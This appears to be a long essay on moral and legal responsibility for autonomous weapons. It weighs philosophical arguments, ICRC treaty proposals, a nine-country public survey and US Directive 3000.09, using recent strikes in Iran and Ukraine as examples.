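Something like this may have happened after an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics quickly blamed AI. But former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the mistake was human, and that analysts had missed public information showing a school inside the military compound, as well as changes in satellite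 images. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's part in the strike as unclear. If Albergotti's sources are right, the talk of AI drew attention away from the people and databases that needed correcting. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), complained that the debate about AI obscured the guilt of American human beings.

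Saying that people decided can also be a way to avoid questions. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that during the same war the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". We cannot tell from that promise how long anyone looked at a target before approving it.

The worry about excuses is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "the AI decided", but it does not show that the phrase is false. A man whose dog has bitten a child can truthfully say that the dog did it, but he can't escape blame by saying so.

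### Is there a third case?

Suppose the man leaves the dog loose in his yard at night to guard the house, and it ignores a burglar and bites a neighbour. The dog is not morally responsible, and the owner has to answer for the bite. But in the functional sense, the dog rather than the owner chose whom to bite.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, uses the term "merely minimal agents" for things that can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for what they do. He counts autonomous weapons and animals among them. This category looks very much like the in-between case that Robillard rules out. Himmelreich means "decide" only in a thin sense, in which a driverless car decides to stop when the light is about to turn red.

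Robillard could reply that thin deciding is not genuine deciding. The disagreement would then be partly about a word, but his argument would still be incomplete. His two alternatives cover every case if the question is whether the weapon can bear moral responsibility. But if it can't, it does not follow that a person made every choice the weapon settled, just as the owner can be answerable for the dog without having chosen its victim.

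The third case does not help Sparrow much either. Himmelreich accepts that autonomous weapons are minimal agents but still argues that the commander can be responsible for what they do. So even if Robillard is wrong that only people decide, he could still be right that only people are responsible for what the weapons do.

### What nobody could have known

Robillard ties responsibility to what people knew or should have known. How much they could have known depends on how one describes the harm.

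The drones in the earlier example match correctly nineteen times in twenty. If the errors are independent and all five drones strike, the chance that at least one hits the wrong thing is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The commander can know this before the launch, but not that a drone will mistakenly hit the armoured tractor. Arandjelović compares this to firing a gun into somebody's head. The shooter cannot predict which parts of the brain he will damage, but the consequences are foreseeable in the sense that matters.

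For the same reason, the death of the tractor's driver does not fit Robillard's idea of a genuine accident. He has in mind malfunctions that nobody could have foreseen. A drone that gets one match in twenty wrong has not malfunctioned when it does so, because testing had already shown that error rate. Any commander knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and Himmelreich adds that we should expect more foresight from people when the stakes are higher and when their job is to make decisions that affect others.

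If the commander uses the drones in conditions unlike those of the tests, it is harder to say what she should have known. Perhaps the testers flew them over open country, but she sends them over a farming district where people have armoured their tractors against shrapnel. The figure of one in twenty is then a poor guide to the real rate, which nobody knows.

Burri gives the example of a programmer who hides that a weapon's software is unpredictable, which she calls reckless. Arandjelović objects that if the programmer knew about the problem, the harm was not really unforeseeable. The objection seems right about her example, but it also narrows the class of harms that nobody could have foreseen. People who know they cannot predict how a weapon will behave in a new place know enough to hesitate, and they can be held responsible for launching it anyway.

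Each person's share of the responsibility does shrink. A commenter on Robillard's post argued that Robillard may have closed the gap in theory but left a practical one, because so many people contribute to what a learning weapon does, each with so slight a connection to the outcome, that it may be impossible to work out what each deserves. In the tractor example, one engineer picked the training pictures, another set the threshold for a match, an official accepted the test results, and the commander assumed that the tests had included farms. Each of them might truthfully say that they did not know enough to foresee the outcome. It is hard to reply that they should have known unless someone laid down beforehand what each was supposed to find out.

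### Choosing a category and choosing a victim

The most serious problem for the view that only people decide is that even a commander who knows everything she could know has not chosen the third vehicle in the column. Ganascia and colleagues point out that for centuries a soldier aimed at a particular target before firing, but with an autonomous weapon people specify the target beforehand, in the abstract, by a rule. The commander of the five drones chose only a category, and something else picked that vehicle at that moment.

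Himmelreich's definition of control makes the problem more exact. A commander controls whether an outcome happens if she can give an order that meets two conditions:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would happen in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not happen in any of them.

The outcome "the drones fly and hit the third vehicle" fails the first condition, because in some similar situations she gives the same order and the drones hit the fourth and fifth vehicles instead, or nothing. The outcome "the drones fly and hit some vehicles or none" meets the conditions, because it covers everything that might follow from her order, and no drone flies without the order. She therefore controls whether people in the square face the risk, but not which of them die.

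Himmelreich argues that this is enough control for responsibility. He imagines a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which one dies, but is plainly responsible for the death. Good intentions do not remove the duty to answer for a decision. If the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save a climber, and both the climber and a ranger die, he has to justify the order even if he does not deserve blame for it.

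On this account, the commander is responsible for taking a risk, not for hitting the tractor itself. The driver's family may well feel that this is too little. Himmelreich mentions several theories under which the commander could also be responsible for the death. Some use a weaker definition of control, and others base responsibility on an earlier act that led to the death and that she did control. None of these theories implies that she picked the tractor.

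Sometimes the main wrong is the choice of which category of object to attack, and Robillard's advice to look at the human choices leads straight to it. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by Russian drones that their operators could not control after launch. The Russians had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, and had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three civilians running for shelter, killing them all. Neither the drone nor any person selected those three, but people did select fuel canisters, and Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

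A defender of Robillard can also point out that gunners do not choose their victims. Gunners who shell a crossroads choose the place and time, and whoever is there may die. People who lay a mine do not even know in which year it will explode. Sparrow accepts part of this comparison. In a passage that Himmelreich quotes, he writes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict what it will do, using it is like using long-range artillery, and the commanding officer remains responsible for the decision to fire.

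The comparison shows that armies have long used force without deciding which particular people would die, and that this excuses nobody. It fits some uses of autonomous weapons almost exactly, because the machine has little left to choose when everything in an area is going to die. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the Bakhmut test that the users simply launch the weapon, knowing it will leave nothing alive in the area they have chosen.

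The comparison with shells is much less exact when the weapon has to tell one thing from another. A shell falls the same way whether the person below is driving a tank or a tractor, but the drones' strikes depend on that difference. The drones may therefore be far less harmful than shells, because they can pass over lorries that a barrage would have destroyed. But their mistakes also follow a pattern. If the image model confuses armoured ambulances with troop carriers, all five drones have the same fault and may all dive at ambulances, which five stray shells have no tendency to do. The errors would then not be independent, and the figure of 23 per cent would be wrong.

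A soldier looking through a sight used to tell the tank from the tractor, and could also hold fire. When drones do this instead, people still decide whether to attack, what category of target to attack and how much risk to accept, but no person chooses the specific victim.

Some opponents of these weapons accept much of Robillard's view. *What's so bad about killer robots* (2016) says the weapons carry out targeting decisions made by their human programmers, but argues that they are still wrong because they replace human agency in war with artificial agency. Other objections depend more on who does the killing. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but concedes that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing, rather than being just a tool people use to kill.

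## The view that machines must not be given decisions to kill

Campaigners for a ban usually say that a machine must never decide to kill, a way of speaking that Robillard thinks is confused. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which some experts then expected within 20 to 30 years. A coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented many objections to the technology and called for national moratoria.

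Campaigners differ on what to ban. Human Rights Watch wanted to outlaw every fully autonomous weapon. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the ICRC's expert Laurent Gisel stressed in August 2026 that the organization wants to ban only weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urges states to start negotiating a treaty and to take up a ban on anti-personnel systems in those negotiations. Campaigners agree most about weapons that target people. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that in a joint appeal in 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross.

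The case for this view combines arguments about dignity, about reasons and about the judgement that the law requires. Only part of the case depends on the machine deciding anything.

### Dignity

Heyns argued that a machine that selects people for death treats them as objects, because it acts on data about them and cannot understand what it is ending. An ICRC expert similarly said in 2026 that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026)). The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the right to life implies a duty not to give a machine the power to start lethal force unless a person determines, in each case, that the killing is legitimate. He draws on due process, which lets a defendant insist that a judge consider the case.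 Even a program that predicted verdicts very accurately would not satisfy that demand.

Suppose the commander's five drones searched for armed men instead of vehicles, and one drone killed a man crossing the square with a rifle. He may well have been a lawful target whom any soldier could have shot. The complaint about dignity is that killing him was never considered by anyone able to understand that he had a life.

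In this form, the argument does not need the claim that the machine decides. Nobody considered the man, and that is true even if the drone merely reacted to a pattern of pixels. The objection would therefore still hold even if Robillard is right about machines.

But if the objection is that nobody has considered the particular person killed, it seems to condemn far too much. Gunners who shell a crossroads have not considered each person there either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Few campaigners want to abolish artillery. They can accept that the objection rules out anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned, but those states acted mainly because mines kill civilians indiscriminately, and hardly because being killed by a mine is an insult to a soldier.

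A better answer is that a drone, unlike a shell, sorts people. It compares the man with a description and kills him because he fits it, while sparing the man beside him. People often mind this kind of treatment more than bad luck. Someone who loses a lottery for a council flat may accept the result, but will be angry if a program rejected the application because of a postcode. This answer does distinguish drones from shells, but it also brings back the claim that the machine decides, in the functional sense, because the objection is now to the machine's sorting.

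But the sorting also saves lives. A barrage would have killed both men, and perhaps a family in the house behind them. A soldier who shoots out of hatred shows his victim little respect either, even though he understands what a life is. Dignity seems a real reason to prefer a human decision, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh a large difference in the number of deaths.

Some critics add that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build such weapons or resist them, as *The machines must not choose who dies* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) warns. This is a reason to worry about who gets the weapons, and it would apply to any weapon that only rich armies could afford.

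### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer two arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). One is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, so no programmer can build a machine that reproduces it. Machine learning weakens this argument, since nobody writes a learned model's rules. But the three also think moral judgement takes abilities, such as moral imagination, that they believe a machine cannot have.

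Their other argument is that even if a machine's choices matched or improved on those of the best human soldier, it would not make them for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins the army to kill people of a group he hates, and who happens to shoot only lawful targets. They argue that something is wrong with sending him to fight, even if he never breaks a rule. The ICRC similarly says that machines, as inanimate objects, will never embody human conscience or ethical values.

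Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold only that a machine's choices would be morally deficient in at least one respect, so saving enough lives might still make up for that deficiency.

Unlike the argument from dignity, this one works only if the machine decides in more than the functional sense, because we only examine the reasons of things that act. When someone fires a rifle, the reasons that matter are the shooter's. If the drone is also a tool, the reasons that matter are the commander's, and she may have a good one, such as keeping the column away from the bridge.

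So the argument faces a version of Robillard's dilemma. The machine must be enough of an agent for its lack of good reasons to be a fault, but not enough of one to have any reasons. Himmelreich's minimal agents, which decide without being responsible, don't seem to resolve this, because a guard dog is also a minimal agent and nobody faults it for biting a burglar without caring about justice. The racist soldier may also be a misleading comparison, since much of what troubles us about him is his hatred, which a drone lacks, and the suspicion that he will break the rules when nobody is watching.

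A defender could reply that the commander had a reason to attack armed men in the square but none that was about this man in particular. That is true, and it matters, but the complaint is now that nobody considered him, which is the argument from dignity again. That argument also applies to the gunners at the crossroads.

Sparrow's argument from respect starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even an enemy must be treated as a person. Killing in war should therefore express some relation between the killer and the person killed. If a robot does the killing, there is nobody on one side of that relation. Sparrow admits that this argument works only if the robot is the killer, but he also has a weaker one for the case where the robot is only a means. He thinks that what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. Customs for treating the enemy's dead differ between societies,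 and breaking them is an insult even though it does the dead no physical harm. Killing by robot might likewise be disrespectful if enough people see it that way.

Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a ban. The weaker form of the argument works whether or not the machine decides anything, but it depends on what people actually think about such weapons.

### The judgement that the law requires

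Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may not attack civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. They also may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Campaigners argue that applying these rules takes human judgement.

Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can understand her fear and hold fire, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two more with weapons. A robot sentry that had shot an intruder once would struggle to tell whether he was dying, slightly hurt or pretending, and might shoot him again. Proportionality raises a further problem. Human Rights Watch quotes Asaro, who calls the standard "abstract, not easily quantified, and highly relative to specific contexts".

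The ICRC's December 2025 position paper gives harder cases. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to sell them keeps his legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is doing so. The two may look identical on camera. States disagree about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a sign of surrender and the United States and Canada treat as an offer to talk. A soldier who puts down his rifle to raise his hands may move much like one who is about to aim it.

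The legal case does not depend on the claim that the machine decides. A weapon that strikes surrendering soldiers is a bad tool for use against soldiers, whatever we call the process inside it. The ICRC's own language shows this independence. An ICRC leaflet (2026) refers to "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", but the position paper states that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The two statements are compatible if "decision" has a functional sense in the leaflet and a moral sense in the position paper.

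Part of Human Rights Watch's case is out of date. It argued in 2012 that a machine without emotions could not work out what the mother intended. Current AI models can describe photographs, and given a clear picture, one might well recognise a worried parent and two toys. It is harder to know whether a drone could do this at dusk, through smoke, against an enemy who has learned what fools it. Better vision would also not reveal why the civilian took the weapons.

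The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose proposal Human Rights Watch describes at length. Arkin wants to fit weapons with an "ethical governor", a program that runs before the weapon fires. It first checks that the attack breaks no legal rule and that the orders require it, then compares the estimated military gain with the estimated civilian harm. Arkin argues that such a machine could obey the law better than people do, because it would process more information and feel no fear, anger or need to protect itself. He conceded that it was too early to tell whether this would work.

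Arkin is right that the fair comparison is with real soldiers. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to show the enemy closing in. He authorised them to shoot, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were among the wounded. Ramos still opposes letting a machine make that decision in close combat, because AI "computes; it does not judge", though he thinks autonomous weapons may work on the open sea or at high altitude. His story doesn't fit this conclusion well, since human judgement failed. It better supports his other suggestion, that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports.

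One of the ICRC's objections would remain even if the software improved. The ICRC says users must judge every possible strike before activating a weapon, which is workable only if a target's legal status is likely to last. A warship's status usually does, but a fighter can become a protected casualty within seconds. Neither a shell nor a drone can recognise surrender, but a gunner chooses where and when the shell lands, whereas the five drones search for targets for 40 minutes. The ICRC adds that using large swarms of such weapons against people could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

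Sari would let a machine do part of the checking, and would presumably ask what the human assessment is for. If its purpose is accuracy, the objection no longer holds once a machine recognises surrender more reliably than soldiers do. If people must make the assessment even when a machine would make it better, the legal argument needs support from the argument about dignity.

### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

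In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a paragraph for the UN experts' text that would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing or using two overlapping kinds of weapon. The first is a lethal autonomous weapon system that would be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and the second is a system "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The first phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned them. The second seems meant for weapons that recognise people indirectly, for instance by their face, their walk or the signal from a soldier's phone.

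A companion paragraph would restrict the remaining systems to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects that are lawful targets only because of their location or current use, such as a hotel where troops are staying. The position paper contrasts a weapon that looks for the signature of a type of submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that looks for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, when fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind.

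The ban would not cover the original five drones because their profile describes armoured vehicles. The drones might still breach the ICRC's other limits, which would keep such weapons away from civilians and require that a user can intervene or, failing that, that the weapon can reliably destroy or disable itself. If the commander replaced the profile with one for armed men, the ban would apply even on a battlefield with no civilians.

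Dignity gives no obvious reason for this distinction. A tank's crew are people too, and the drone that kills them understands no more about their lives than one that hunts men on foot. The ICRC's case rests mainly on the risk of mistakes. A tank is still a tank 40 minutes later, but a man with a rifle may by then be unconscious or be surrendering.

The ICRC's reasons also include risks beyond the battlefield. Police could acquire weapons that target people, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups could also acquire or modify these weapons. A weapon that can recognise only warships would be of little use to any of these groups.

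Existing treaties offer precedents. States first restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996 by requiring measures such as fencing and monitoring. Most states thought this was not enough, so in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. States also banned lasers designed to blind people but kept lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC thinks bans work best when they are adopted before armies have the weapon, as the ban on blinding lasers was.

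It may be late to keep these decisions from machines. According to the position paper, armies at present use autonomous weapons against objects, but if the drones that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes near Bakhmut were searching for soldiers, such weapons have already been used against people. The precedent of landmines is also weaker than it was. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland announced that they would leave too, all citing the war between Russia and Ukraine (SIPRI).

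Other lawyers doubt that new law is needed. Valentin Jeutner of Lund University argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons comprehensively, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The ICRC agrees that existing rules impose strict limits and that a rigorous legal review should already stop some weapons. But it argues that states disagree about what those rules forbid and that a treaty would settle the disagreement.

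The experts' draft contained no such ban. In November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

### A survey in nine countries

Campaigners often appeal to public revulsion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how far that revulsion extends. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how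 much they left to the machine.

| | Supports decisions | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

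In every country, people rated the three lethal uses lower on average than the three non-lethal ones, and rated the autonomous defence system lowest of all. Removing the human reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. But the average rating for the autonomous defence system fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In the other countries, it was at the midpoint or slightly above it, towards acceptance.

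Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents objected on principle, for example by agreeing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Objecting on principle was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI is good for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 of a point more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. For the autonomous defence system alone, objecting on principle predicted lower support, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor.

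People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may also expect rival states to have it. The survey was done only once, so it cannot show what causes these attitudes. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have much more direct experience of drones.

### The dictates of public conscience

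These opinions could matter in law because of the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both the principles and the dictates. Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the Call*, some think it merely repeats customary law, others treat it as a separate source of law, and others use it to interpret other rules. The ICRC's position paper leaves the clause aside.

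The survey lends campaigners some support. In each of nine diverse countries, including China and the United States, people rated the same use lowest, so the unease is not confined to Western activists. Differences between countries accounted for only about five per cent of the variation in overall support.

But unease falls well short of a moral judgment against the weapon. An average near the middle of the scale could mean that people are evenly split between finding the weapon abhorrent and being happy with it, or that most have no firm view. The question also described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units". Jungherr and colleagues think that principled objection would probably have predicted the ratings more strongly if the weapon had been offensive. But they did not ask about an offensive weapon, or about a drone that hunts individual people, which the ICRC wants to ban.

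A deeper problem with using any poll to measure conscience is that majorities can be wrong. If most people in all nine countries approved of shooting prisoners, the law would still protect prisoners, and campaigners would rightly say that public opinion was wrong, so they can hardly treat a poll as decisive when it supports them. Support for military AI also rises with general enthusiasm for AI, so a protection that depended on polls might weaken just because people came to like AI in civilian life.

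A survey is more directly relevant to Sparrow's argument from convention, because conventions depend on what people think. The drop in support when nobody oversees a lethal system is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that people see such killing as disrespectful. Respondents rated how appropriate the system was, and someone who doesn't care about the enemy's dignity might still give it a low rating for fear that it would malfunction and fire on their own side.

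## The view that machines may select targets within limits people set

People who would allow autonomous weapons can agree with campaigners against them that a drone has no conscience and does not know what a death is. They hold that a commander may still let the drone pick targets if people have tested it, have set limits on its use and will answer for the results.

### Soldiers as the standard

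Ronald Arkin, who proposed an "ethical governor" that would check each attack before a weapon fired, compares machines with how soldiers actually behave. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating them.

Arkin attributes some of this to anger and some to fear. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to guess whether a speeding car carries a bomb or has bad brakes. If he waits and guesses wrong, he may die. An army can let a robot wait, because it would lose only a machine. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller (2016) quotes Joseph Dyer, a retired American admiral, who called the ability to "fire second" one of the great arguments for armed robots.

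This is a strong argument for a robot at a checkpoint but a weaker one for the commander's five drones, which attack vehicles that are not threatening them. If she used remote-controlled drones, their pilots would sit far from the battlefield and have little to fear. To show that machines should select targets, Arkin would have to compare machines with those pilots as well as with the frightened soldier.

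Arkin's other main argument, which also applies to the pilots, is that he thinks software could avoid the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. Software that follows written rules may avoid this habit, but a learned image model has a similar fault, because it fits every image to patterns from its training pictures.

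### Schmitt on existing law

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, wrote a well-known reply to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report. He argues that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully anywhere, for instance because nobody can aim it at a military target. Whether any other weapon is lawful depends on how it is used. An autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians might therefore be lawful in a tank battle in the desert but unlawful in a town. A ban would forbid both uses, although existing law already forbids using it in the town.

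Proportionality looks harder for a machine, but Schmitt argues that people can do much of the weighing beforehand. They would decide how much harm a given kind of target could justify, and software would estimate the likely harm before each strike.

Suppose the commander judges that destroying a tank justifies risking one civilian at most, because the column is about to take the bridge. Twenty minutes after the launch, her own engineers blow up the bridge. The tanks now matter much less, and the same risk may be excessive, but the drones have no radio and keep using the old figure. A shorter flight would reduce this problem, and a radio link that let her change the figure would remove most of it, so Schmitt's answer works best for weapons with tight time limits or a working radio.

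The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so it could even give an attacker a legal reason to use an autonomous weapon. This would be the case if the weapon could achieve the same military result with less harm to civilians.

Existing law is enough only if people broadly agree on what it requires. The ICRC complains that states disagree, and this is a real problem because a commander who thinks she checked enough and a prosecutor who thinks she did not can both cite the same rule.

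### Müller's balance of harms

The philosopher Vincent Müller agrees that the law forbids no weapon merely for being autonomous, and calls it "an empirical question" whether such weapons will comply with the law. He expected them to recognise tanks and submarines fairly soon, but to have great trouble for some time in telling a fighter from a civilian. He would leave that judgement to the commander, who could release the weapon only where it doesn't have to tell them apart, such as an area of ocean that she has good reason to believe only the enemy's navy occupies.

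In the rest of his case, Müller weighs benefits against drawbacks. Robots do not rape, panic or take revenge, and they spare soldiers as well as civilians. But they have little common sense, and governments may go to war more readily if fewer of their own troops will die. Müller accepts that wars could become more likely in the short run. He thinks the weapons are good news if that effect is small.

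How small the increase in wars must be depends on how many lives the weapons save. If they cut the deaths in an average war by a fifth, they would save lives overall only if wars became less than 25 per cent more frequent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Müller doesn't estimate either number, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Later evidence weakens one of Müller's supporting arguments. He expects the weapons' records to make wrongful killings rarer, and compares them to police body cameras, which he says make officers much less likely to commit crimes. But a randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., found that the cameras had no detectable effect on their use of force. Body cameras also rely on officers' fear of being caught, which drones don't have, so a drone's records can deter only the people who build and launch it. The records may still help investigators, which is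 Müller's other reason for wanting them.

Müller also writes that the consequences "would certainly be bad" if such weapons became cheap and easy to obtain. In 2016 he expected the United States, China and Russia to have them first. Small attack drones costing a few hundred dollars are now in common use in Ukraine, and software that recognises targets is easy to copy. By Müller's reasoning, the case for these weapons therefore depends heavily on stopping their spread.

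His recommendations are stricter than his title suggests. He wants binding technical standards for distinction and proportionality, and would make it a war crime to manufacture or distribute weapons that don't meet them.

### Speed and jammed radios

Soldiers have more immediate reasons to want these weapons. Müller mentions a German system that protects vehicles from incoming missiles and reacts in under 400 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve a shot. Radio signals travel badly under water, so a person may be unable to steer a weapon there. In Ukraine, each side jams the other's drones. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on these weapons argued in War on the Rocks that the war had shown why AI-enabled weapons are necessary, since electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds the argument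 that the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

Speed is a very good reason to automate missile defence, but it hardly applies to drones that circle for 40 minutes looking for tanks. Speed can also be a danger. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September.

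If the enemy can jam the link to the five drones, a person cannot approve each strike but may still be able to choose the targets. The operator can pick a vehicle while the link works and leave the drone to follow it through the last stretch, where jamming is usually worst. This fails when the enemy jams the whole route, or when the tanks are hiding and nobody has seen them yet. The military argument for letting a machine select targets is strongest in those cases.

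### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known official version of the permissive view is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The central rule of the 2023 version is that designers must build each weapon so that the people using it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

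The rule does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander can exercise her judgement before the launch, when she chooses the place, the time and the kind of target. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have said at the UN talks that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting.

Most of the directive's substance lies in a procedure called senior review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, they must verify that:

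- commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over its use;
- it will finish its attack within the time and area they intend, or else break off or ask an operator;
- its design and planned use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
- testers assess it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

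The review applies only to some weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group. The directive's 2023 distinction is much the same as the one the chair of the UN experts put on record in September 2026. The rules apply to some simple cases as follows.

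| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drones that search a square for any armoured vehicle | Yes, before development and before use |
| Drones built only to hit vehicles that an operator has picked | No, because they are semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| A sentry gun that selects and shoots people near a base | Yes, because the exemption for defence covers only attacks on objects |
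| A device that jams enemy equipment by itself without physical force | No, if it is non-lethal |
| A landmine | The directive does not apply to mines |

If the commander's army were American, her drones would need both approvals. They would need them again if the army planned to use them in a setting substantially different from the one the reviewers had approved. Moving them from open country to a district full of armoured tractors might well require new approval. Changing the target profile from vehicles to armed men very probably would too, because it changes the intended targets. The officials could approve targeting armed men, whereas the ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid it.

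Lawfare explains that the directive neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of weapon, and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, told C4ISRNET in *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* that it sets out a process and does not answer the larger question of what the department's policy on autonomy is. Many people have nonetheless taken the directive for a ban. Müller wrote that American policy included a moratorium on weapons without a human in the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) criticizes Pentagon officials for repeatedly assuring audiences that policy requires a human in the loop, which it never has.

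The review's practical effect is also unclear. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon of the relevant kind, or perhaps the deputy secretary of defense had waived the requirement, which is allowed "in cases of urgent military need".

### Whether the directive has changed

The department does not seem to have replaced the directive in 2025, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that it was last updated in 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision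 cycle. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

The order favors faster adoption. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and commanders to stay accountable. A January 2026 strategy memo had already included the phrase "speed wins", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

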